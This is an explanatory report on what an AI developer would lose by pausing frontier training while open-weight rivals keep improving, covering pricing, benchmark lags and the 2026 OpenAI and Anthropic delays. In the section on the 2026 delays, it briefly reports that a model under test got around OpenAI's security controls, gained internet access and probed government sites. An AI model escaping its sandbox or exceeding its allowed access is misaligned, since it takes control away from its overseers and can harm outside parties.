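# What a Paused AI Developer Would Lose to Open-Weight Rivals

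## What an AI developer puts at risk by pausing while open-weight rivals continue

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, a pause means that a developer temporarily stops training more capable models but keeps selling its existing ones. Supporters want pauses to give safety research and security time to catch up with the models. Opponents answer that rivals would use that time to close the gap with the developer. Some of those rivals publish open-weight models, which let anyone download the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with the right hardware can then run the model or sell access to it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn most of their money from closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners.

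A leading company that paused might lose customers, pricing power and investors' confidence. People disagree about how much it would lose, and about whether developers and governments resist a pause more from fear of that loss than from fear for national security. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the autumn of 2026, so some of the evidence now comes from real but short delays.

### How a developer earns and spends money

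Closed developers sell their models in two main ways. Individuals and firms subscribe to a chat application or coding tool, usually for a flat monthly fee per user. Software companies and other businesses use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. The developer charges for API access by the token, a fragment of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. Subscription income changes only when people join, leave or switch plans, while API income rises and falls with the amount of work customers send. An API customer can also send one kind of work elsewhere and keep the rest where it is.

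A developer's costs include training models and serving customers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, and developers can use its success at prediction to forecast how strong the finished model will be. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that scores well. This teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and act as a helpful assistant. A developer can run fresh reinforcement learning on a model it pretrained months earlier, so its products can keep improving for a while without a new pretraining run.

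Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays before the first sale, however much the model is later used. Serving costs grow with use, because every answer takes up chips and electricity. To recover its investment in training, the developer has to charge more than the cost of serving. Pausing saves less than the full cost of training, because large developers sign compute commitments, contracts that oblige them to pay for computing capacity in future years. A company that stops a training run still owes that money, though it can recover some of the idle chips' value by using them for customers or other research.

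### How an open-weight model caps the price

The developer of an open-weight model pays to train it, but a cloud provider that downloads the weights has no training cost to recover. Unless the licence forbids commercial hosting, any provider can therefore profit at any price above its own running cost. Since the providers all sell the same model, customers have little reason to pay one much more than another, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of supplying it. Economists call this process commoditization. Publication is also hard to reverse, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have already made.

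A closed developer can charge more than hosts charge for the best open-weight substitute, as long as its own model is better. This price premium can't exceed what the extra quality is worth to the customer.

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to summarize claims. It can buy an open-weight model from a host for $1 a task, but a closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the insurer $3 a task in corrections. The insurer will therefore pay up to $4 a task for the closed model. At $4.10, it would do better to buy the open one and correct the mistakes. The insurer stays with the closed model only while *p* ≤ *c* + *v*, where *p* is the closed model's price, *c* is the open model's price and *v* is the value of the closed model's extra quality.

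Suppose the closed developer spends $1.50 to serve each task and charged $6 before the open model appeared, when the insurer's only alternative was to pay staff to do the work. The open model forces the price down to $4. The insurer and every customer like it stay, so the developer's market share doesn't change. But its revenue per task falls by a third, and the margin that pays for training shrinks from $4.50 to $2.50.

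During a pause, *v*, the value of the extra quality, shrinks because the leader's model stays the same while open-weight models improve. Once *v* falls to $1 a task, the developer can charge at most $2, and its margin is 50 cents, a fifth of the earlier $2.50. The insurer still has not switched models. Lower prices may attract more work, but the developer would need five times as many tasks to earn the same total margin.

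Moving work to another model takes money and time and carries risk, because the customer has to rewrite software and test it again. If this switching cost comes to 50 cents a task, the developer can charge 50 cents more before the insurer leaves. But some customers may value the extra quality at only 50 cents. To keep them, the developer would have to drop its price to $1.50, which is exactly what it spends on serving. It does better to hold the price for customers who need the quality and let the others go.

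### Customers, prices and company value

The example shows why the number of customers who leave is a poor measure of the damage. A developer can often keep customers by cutting its price, and if it cuts early, it may keep nearly all of them but lose much of its profit. If it holds its price, it may lose many small customers with little effect on profit.

Company value can move separately from both, because investors pay for profits that they expect years ahead. If investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely, and discount future profit at 10% a year, they will value it at $100 billion. A pause that delayed all of that profit by six weeks would reduce the company's value by about 1%. If investors instead concluded that open-weight rivals would use those weeks to narrow the gap permanently, and cut their forecast of annual profit by a fifth, the company would lose $20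 billion of value, even before it lost any customers. Investors may therefore care less about the length of a pause than about what they think it means for later years. Anthropic's share price now reflects this judgement daily. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and they rose on the day it announced its delay.

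### Kinds of halt

A full pause stops all training of more capable models, including the reinforcement learning that would have improved current products. Developers can also take narrower measures. A pretraining delay postpones the first and largest stage of training a new model, while other research and sales continue. Customers notice nothing at first because they would have waited months for the new model anyway, and any loss of income comes around the date it would have gone on sale. A release hold keeps a finished model from general sale. The developer loses income soonest under this option because it has already paid for a product it could be selling, though its engineers can keep learning from the model during the hold.

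The losses also depend on who else stops. In a lone pause, one leading developer halts while all its rivals continue, closed and open-weight alike. In a joint pause, the leading closed developers halt together and only open-weight developers continue. Suppose that during a lone pause, a closed rival releases a model that the insurer values at $4 a task more than the open one, and sells it for $4. The insurer pays $3 more than the open model costs and gets $4 of extra quality, so it gains $1 a task. To match that offer, the paused developer has to cut its own price from $4 to $3, even if open-weight models have not improved. A joint pause would remove this pressure and leave only the slower pressure from improving open-weight models.

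The speed of that squeeze depends on the lag between a capability's appearance in the best closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. OpenAI's leaders use the distinction between acting alone and acting jointly in their own argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and that they say OpenAI's September halt came "at a real competitive cost".

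### The delays of 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has carried out a full pause. Each stopped part of its work, and the parts were different.

Before its September halt, OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, but smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI expected its new safeguards to add about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, even after the halt ended.

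That same month OpenAI slowed work on a forthcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official on OpenAI's "plans to delay the release". This was close to a release hold, but OpenAI was slowing the model's development as well as its sale.

The September halt began after a model under test got around OpenAI's security controls and gained access to the internet. The incident took place on 20 September and OpenAI disclosed it on the 25th, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, but the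 public learned this only three weeks later, from an announcement covered in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026).

The halt lasted six days counting from the disclosure, but it may have lasted as long as eleven. Kahn quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote at the time that use of the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests the halt began earlier. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The halt therefore affected work inside the company, not sales to customers.

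Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in September that the pause would be so short. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Any customer or investor who reacted then was responding to a pause with no end date.

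Anthropic's delay is longer and affects the other stage of training, pretraining. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A week of delay also probably means losing more progress than it once did. ABC News reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

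Anthropic's customers kept access to all its current models, the newest of which had gone on sale on 9 November, and smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. But the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building and running models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved before. As part of its slowdown, it had also held new frontier models back from general release until it had better classifiers, the programs that screen requests for misuse. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experiment in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more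 capable.

Amodei does not call any of this a pause in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. The commenter offered no evidence, but the doubt is reasonable because outsiders cannot see the schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed.

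The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The same modelling suggests that the 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it for every advance, would set back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the six-week delay. These forecasts are about capability, and the effect on sales may differ. A customer waiting for the next Claude model may have to wait the full six weeks even if Anthropic's research has barely slowed. Since pretraining will not start before January, any sales lost to that wait will fall in 2027 at the earliest.

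## Two views of how much a pause would cost

The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, so nobody has yet seen what a long pause does to a leading developer's business. Any estimate of the effect depends on what customers are paying for. If they pay for the newest capability, a developer that stops producing it will soon have little to charge extra for, but customers who want a dependable service built around a model may keep paying long after the model has stopped improving. Most writers who developed these positions were arguing about company valuations or business strategy, and few discuss a halt, so their arguments need some adapting.

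### Why the losses could be fast and large

Fortune (2023) reported that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, warned colleagues in an early April 2023 memo that freely available models were eroding the company's lead in AI. The memo leaked, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published it in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

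A month before Sernau wrote, someone had leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model made by Meta. Within weeks volunteers had it following instructions and running on a laptop. Sernau credited much of this to low-rank adaptation, a technique that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, stored as the product of two narrow matrices. For an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix of weights, a volunteer might train an 8,000 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 8,000 matrix, which together hold 64,000 numbers instead of 64 million. An update cost about $100. Corrections can also be combined, so one person could add an improvement in dialogue to another's improvement in reasoning, whereas a company that trained a new giant model from scratch discarded such improvements. Sernau also cited a test of Koala, an open model that cost $100 to train. More than half the time, users either preferred it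 to ChatGPT or had no preference. He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and he advised Google to publish some models of its own.

SemiAnalysis said on publication that it disagreed, and Sernau was certainly early. Open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT when he wrote, until July 2024, according to a later comparison by SemiAnalysis. They first roughly matched a leading closed model that December, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of tests and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. But the circumstances partly support him, because OpenAI had spent the intervening period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter, so the gap first closed while the capability of its products was barely improving. A full pause would be harsher, because it would also have stopped OpenAI's work on reasoning models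 in those months.

By December 2026, even Nicolas (2026), who defends the companies' valuations in *The moat is moot*, accepted that individual models have no moat because any given level of capability soon becomes cheap. Nicolas argues that developers make their money by staying ahead. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many models, closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. Nicolas attributes the increase to Anthropic and OpenAI typically releasing a new model every eight weeks, while open-weight developers need about four months to match one. By the time rivals catch up with one model, the companies are already charging a premium for a newer one. However, the ratio compares average prices, so it could also have risen because buyers of open models switched to smaller, cheaper ones.

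Nicolas uses this to reassure investors, but it is bad news for a company that wants to pause. On these figures, a developer normally has two successors to a model on sale by the time open-weight developers match it. A developer that released nothing in those four months would be charging a premium for a model when customers could buy an equivalent from any company that hosts open-weight models.

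The economists Garicano and Saá-Requejo (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Three theses on AI value capture*, using the theory of industrial competition. Facebook keeps its users because their friends are there, but language model users have no such tie and can switch supplier by changing a setting. Developers, they argue, therefore have to put their income into the next training run and "cannot stop and harvest". Their precedent is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead. But EMI got into trouble by continuing the race, which suggests that developers might gain from a joint pause that let all of them spend less.

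Sernau expected customers to leave. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, thinks the damage can happen even if they stay, because open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". He wrote this in October, just after Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and then, three days later, the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. Patience expects the free model to be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for the closed one. If he is right, a paused developer could keep its customers and still lose its margin, as happened with the insurer in the earlier example.

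Alderson (2026), in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, uses the theory of contestable markets to explain why an alternative matters even when nobody is using it. A firm with few competitors still has to price as if it had many when its customers have a cheap and credible alternative. He expects that if the leading developers raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would move to open-weight models, especially for undemanding work. Alderson admits that the theory strictly assumes a newcomer risks almost nothing by entering, which is far from true of training a leading model. Still, a paused developer could lose customers in the same way by holding its price steady while open-weight models improved.

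Customers may not have to decide to switch models. Patience reports that Google's new agent for office work chooses a model for each job by quality and cost, and that Microsoft has released a small model for the same purpose. Sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it is called routing. When software makes the choice, a developer whose model has stopped improving can lose work one task at a time.

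### The comparison with generic drugs

Writers on open-weight models often compare them to generic drugs. Brantley (2026), in *Who's Afraid Of Open Source?*, calls them "generic intelligence". His example is Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that earned Pfizer more than $12 billion a year at its peak. After its patent expired in 2011, other factories began making the same molecule, and by his account the price of the brand-name pill fell by more than 90%.

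Generic drug prices fall further as more manufacturers compete. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019), a study for the US Food and Drug Administration, covered 181 products that first faced a generic between 2015 and 2017. It compared the generic's price with the brand's price just before the generic arrived. The typical generic was 39% cheaper with one generic maker, 54% with two, 79% with four, and over 95% with six or more. These figures use the prices manufacturers received, and the reductions in pharmacies' invoice prices were somewhat smaller.

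*Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), a newer study by ASPE, the research office of the US health department, found milder effects. It used Medicare records from 2007 to 2022 and found that prices fell by 20% with about three competitors. With ten or more, prices had fallen by 70% to 80% three years after the first generic arrived. Some of the difference comes from the methods. The FDA study took medians across different drugs, and the drugs that attract many makers tend to have the most patients. ASPE measured how the price of the same drug changed as competitors arrived, so its figures are the better guide to the effect of an extra competitor.

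The comparison works well for companies that host the same open-weight model, since they all sell the same weights, just as generic makers all sell the same molecule. It works less well between that model and a closed one. Conrad and Lutter counted products as the same only if they had the same active ingredient, form, strength and way of being taken. An open-weight model has different weights from Claude or GPT and makes different mistakes, so it is only a near substitute. ASPE excluded biosimilars, which are near substitutes for complex biological medicines rather than identical copies, because it expected their prices to behave very differently.

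Anthropic's customers evidently did not regard a much cheaper Chinese model as the same product as Claude. Garicano and Saá-Requejo report that in May 2026 the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. That 95% discount is as deep as the one the FDA study found for drugs with six or more generic makers. American pharmacies fill 91% of prescriptions with generics, yet Anthropic was expecting $10.9 billion of revenue that quarter.

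The comparison with generic drugs would fit better the longer a pause lasted. Alderson notes that drug companies defend their prices by working on treatments a step ahead of the generics. A developer that stopped training would give up that defence, because its model would stay fixed, as a drug's molecule does, while the imitations kept getting closer to it.

### Why a leader might pause at modest cost

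In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (June 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes the opposing case, starting from what closed developers sell besides raw capability. He thinks the central economic question is whether users will keep paying far more for the best closed models, and that coding agents are the first large market where they clearly do. He argues that people who depend on these agents for their work won't settle for good enough, because the better tool visibly increases what they produce, and says he would pay $2,000 a month himself.

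Lambert attributes the premium to integration. A closed developer designs the model, the software that gives it tools and the systems that serve it to work together, while the maker of an open-weight model has to allow for many different set-ups. He compares the closed product to an iPhone. A buyer could save money with an Android phone, but at work its many small annoyances would outweigh the savings. He expects the leading closed developers to become an oligopoly like the cloud industry, worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion each within five to ten years. He expects open-weight models to grow more slowly and in other areas, mainly in cheap, narrow tasks that companies build for themselves. He says many businesses already want to switch to open-weight models but find them too weak on tasks unlike those in their training.

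Lambert assumes throughout that the closed developers keep improving. In his account, customers pay for the best model, and if one developer paused alone, the best would soon be another company's closed model. His argument is more reassuring for a joint pause, because open-weight developers start from behind. He also observes that companies that install an open-weight model tend not to replace it, because setting it up is expensive. The same reluctance to switch should help a paused developer keep its existing customers. But it would also make some losses permanent, because a company that chose an open-weight model during the pause would have little reason to return.

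In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the financial data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) attributes the company's staying power more to customers' inertia than to the quality of its models. He estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but says switching costs do not fade in the same way. Customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their automated systems for testing and releasing software and their procedures for regulatory compliance. More than 1,000 customers pay over $1 million a year, and Rolfes thinks they stay for the integration and support, which open weights don't supply. However, he offers no record of how customers behave when a supplier stops improving, and he says he assumed these ties are holding when he gave Anthropic a high score for staying power.

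Contracts also tie customers to large developers. Alderson points out that these developers guarantee a level of service and accept legal obligations of confidentiality, which a buyer may not get from a cheap host. But security can count against a closed developer, because a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone.

The rivals might also slow down if the leaders did. Some developers of open-weight models practise distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if this is how they keep up, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If the closed developers paused together, these rivals would run out of better answers to copy. A pause by one developer would slow them much less, since they could still learn from the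 closed developers that kept training.

Developers might also stop releasing their weights if they caught up with the leaders. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that publishing weights does not pay for itself, and that companies do it partly for prestige and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead. A Chinese developer that overtook Claude or GPT would probably keep its weights private. This fits Meta's decision in October to keep its strongest model closed and give away another. If the argument is right, open-weight competition would weaken as rivals caught up with a paused leader. The leader would then face a new closed rival, which could take its customers but would have less reason to give the product away.

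The remaining argument is that a paused developer would save the money it spends on training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that the company made a profit on answering requests and that without the cost of training it would be "a very profitable company", as Willison (2025) recorded. He has also told an interviewer that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so much, according to Search Engine Journal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, concluded from the August remark that OpenAI was "default alive", meaning its business would be sustainable even if it stopped training that day and received no new money from investors.

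Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes a related claim by Anthropic's Amodei, who treats each model as a separate company that earns back more than its training cost. In his account, the developer reports a loss only because it is already paying for the next model, which costs far more. If he is right, a developer that skipped the next model would keep the profit on the current one.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) checks these claims against GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. It estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion in those months and spent $4 billion on computing to serve its users. Salaries, marketing and administration used up roughly all of the remaining $2 billion. On that estimate, OpenAI would have broken even without research costs, well short of "very profitable". GPT-5 also did not earn back its development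 costs, since OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the model's launch.

The estimate also shows the value of more time. At $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to bring in $5 billion, even before salaries and marketing. It had only four because competitors, especially Google, were catching up and OpenAI replaced it. A joint pause could give every closed model more time to earn money, unless open-weight rivals forced its price down first. The figures have changed since 2025. Nicolas cites readings of Anthropic's prospectus that put its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at between 65% and 85%.

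### Four questions that divide the two views

1. How long does a paused developer's product stay ahead? Nicolas's figures suggest about four months, while Rolfes thinks half of a benchmark lead survives for six to twelve. The answer also depends on whether reinforcement learning stops along with pretraining.

2. How readily do customers move? Garicano and Saá-Requejo describe a program that calls a model through an API, and Rolfes describes a coding agent tied into a company's testing and compliance systems. Both may be right about their own case, and then the loss depends on how much of a developer's income comes from each kind of customer. Garicano and Saá-Requejo add a complication. They think that in most jobs the newest model is worth only slightly more than one six months old. That would make customers patient with a paused supplier, but it would also make them content with a cheaper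 one.

3. What share of costs can the developer save? Altman's remark treats the whole training bill as avoidable. Compute commitments and the salaries of researchers whom the company wants to keep would continue through a short pause, so the saving could be small in the first months and grow only as contracts ran out. The loss of customers would be growing over the same period.

4. Do investors value present revenue or expected growth? Rolfes calculates that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in June required annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, when the company was earning at a rate of about $47 billion a year. His assumptions also give a rough value for a company that stopped growing fast. If Anthropic turned 30% to 35% of that $47 billion into free cash, and investors wanted a 12% return and expected 3% annual growth, the business would be worth roughly $160 billion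 to $180 billion, less than a fifth of its price. A developer could therefore keep every customer, save most of its training costs and still lose most of its market value, if investors took the pause to mean that the growth was over.

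## How long a paused leader's products stay ahead of open-weight models

Recent measurements show open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests, and the range is wide enough to give some support to both Nicolas and Rolfes.

### Recent measurements of the lag

The newest figures, from 3 December, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests them. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when the first closed model on sale scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the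 lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured on launch day is therefore the shortest it will be until the next release. Other launch-day lags were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from a US company, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

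The research group Epoch AI averaged the lag over time instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated its index many times on random samples of the results. It treated an open-weight model as level, or not significantly behind, if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Their margins of error overlap enough that the 5% rule can count them as level.

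The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a longer lag. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, although it had looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

The difference came mainly from tests that the developer had not reported, including some that are not public. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored between 96% and 97%, close to OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, which scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

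GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, showed a similar pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level overall with a six-month-old OpenAI model. It matched the best American models on mathematics, but its PortBench score of 42% was no better than DeepSeek's.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's scores, gives quite different lags for the same two models, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?* found the same split across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to public benchmarks. Public benchmarks also don't include a business's own work, so the longer lags are probably the better guide to demanding work that is new to a model.

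Raschka and Epoch both counted only publicly available models. A closed developer may have a stronger unreleased model, which it could release during a pretraining delay unless it had also imposed a release hold. This would extend its lead without any new training.

### Why easy tasks go first

Kimi K3 shows how much the gap depends on the task. When Moonshot launched it in July 2026, Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, placed it above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month. Kimi K3 also cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

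A week after the launch, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, reported results on a much longer task in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven.

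Small differences in reliability grow over a long job. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 32-step job about 72% of the time. At 97% a step, it completes the job only 38% of the time. A customer who asks for one step at a time would hardly notice the difference. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect.

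Open-weight models may be particularly weak at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best of them with earlier closed models on an index of hacking tasks alone, and finds a longer lag than Epoch's average for general ability. But the gap has narrowed. The British institute had earlier estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

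CAISI's statistics show why the lead runs out on easy tasks first. Its method, borrowed from the scoring of school exams, gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The odds that a model solves a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, depend only on *θ* − *δ*. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high on every task.

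The practical effect of this fixed ratio depends on how difficult the task is. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.6% of the time, and few customers would pay much extra for that improvement. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 61% of the time. The open-weight model is close to useless for that work, and the closed one may be worth a high price.

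A paused developer would lose its advantage in summarizing documents long before its advantage in running a week-long software project. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise expects open-weight models to gain share first in repetitive automation. For software tasks, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the point where closed models start to have an advantage at about eight hours of human work, and concludes that either kind of model will do for shorter tasks.

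Closed developers normally replace the tasks they lose to open-weight models with more valuable ones, which keeps those models in what Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". During a full pause, the developer would keep losing easier tasks without adding harder ones.

The lag before customers switch can be shorter or longer than any of these measurements. For an insurer that needs claims summarized, an open-weight model may have been good enough a year ago, in which case the leader's newer abilities make no difference. A bank may wait months after an equivalent model appears, because it has to test the model and get compliance approval.

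### When a frozen model would lose its lead

If open-weight models trail by *L* months and keep up their present pace, they will match a frozen model about *L* months after its launch. Because the lag is counted from launch, part of the lead has already gone when a pause begins. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, went on sale on 9 November 2026. Open-weight models would match it in February 2027 if they trail by three months, or in July 2027 if they trail by eight.

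According to Nicolas, the leaders' releases are usually eight weeks apart, so a six-week delay is three-quarters of the usual gap. The table shows how much of the old model's lead is left when its successor arrives on time and when it arrives six weeks late.

| Lag of open-weight models | They match Fable 5.2 in | Lead left if the successor is on time | Lead left if it is six weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
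| 3 months (13 weeks) | February 2027 | 5 weeks | None: they matched it a week earlier |
| 4 months (17 weeks) | March 2027 | 9 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 8 months (35 weeks) | July 2027 | 27 weeks | 21 weeks |

Six weeks is just enough to use up the lead on the shortest estimate, but would leave the developer five months ahead on the longest. If the developer began a full six-month pause on the day of a launch and the lag were three months, it would have no lead for the last three months of the pause. If the lag were eight months, it would still have a two-month lead when the pause ended, though it would then need to train a successor.

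The last column probably overstates how much Anthropic will lose from its delay, because Anthropic postponed pretraining and not its next release. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3. Within about three months, Moonshot had improved the model enough to pass OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes. Anthropic could make similar improvements to its current models during the delay.

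The dates in the table also assume that followers improve as fast as the leader did before it paused. If their pace differs, the time they need is *L* × *g* / *f*, where *g* is the leader's former pace and *f* is theirs. Mozilla provides figures for both, based on METR's measurements of the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In September it estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, and that task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models. At those rates, the followers would need only 3.1 months to match a paused leader.

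However, the leaders have since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the lag were still 4.4 months and the followers' pace unchanged, the followers would need about 4.8 months to catch up with a leader that stopped now, because the capability gap would be larger than before. METR has changed its tasks, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

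### The falling price of a given level of ability

A frozen product also loses value because the cost of slightly weaker models keeps falling. If hosts cut the price of the insurer's open-weight alternative from $1 a task to 50 cents, the most the insurer would pay for the closed model would drop from $4 to $3.50, even though the open-weight model had not improved.

Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. In six weeks, the price would drop by about a fifth at the slowest rate and by more than a third at the median rate.

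Prices of more recent models suggest a slower fall. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens when OpenAI launched it in August 2025. Seven months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored almost as well on Epoch's index and cost $4.50. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI places at about GPT-5's level, cost $3.48 in April. These prices imply a fall by a factor of about four a year, or about 15% in six weeks.

Prices per token are only a rough guide to cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. When CAISI measured the total cost of tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

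GPT-5.4 mini also shows that closed models add to this pressure. If one developer paused alone, other closed developers would keep releasing small, cheap models that matched its older ones. A joint pause would stop some of these releases, though each developer could still cut the cost of serving its existing models.

The price of near-leading performance can also fall quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September Mozilla cited a model that scored two index points lower and cost 30% of Fable 5's list price.

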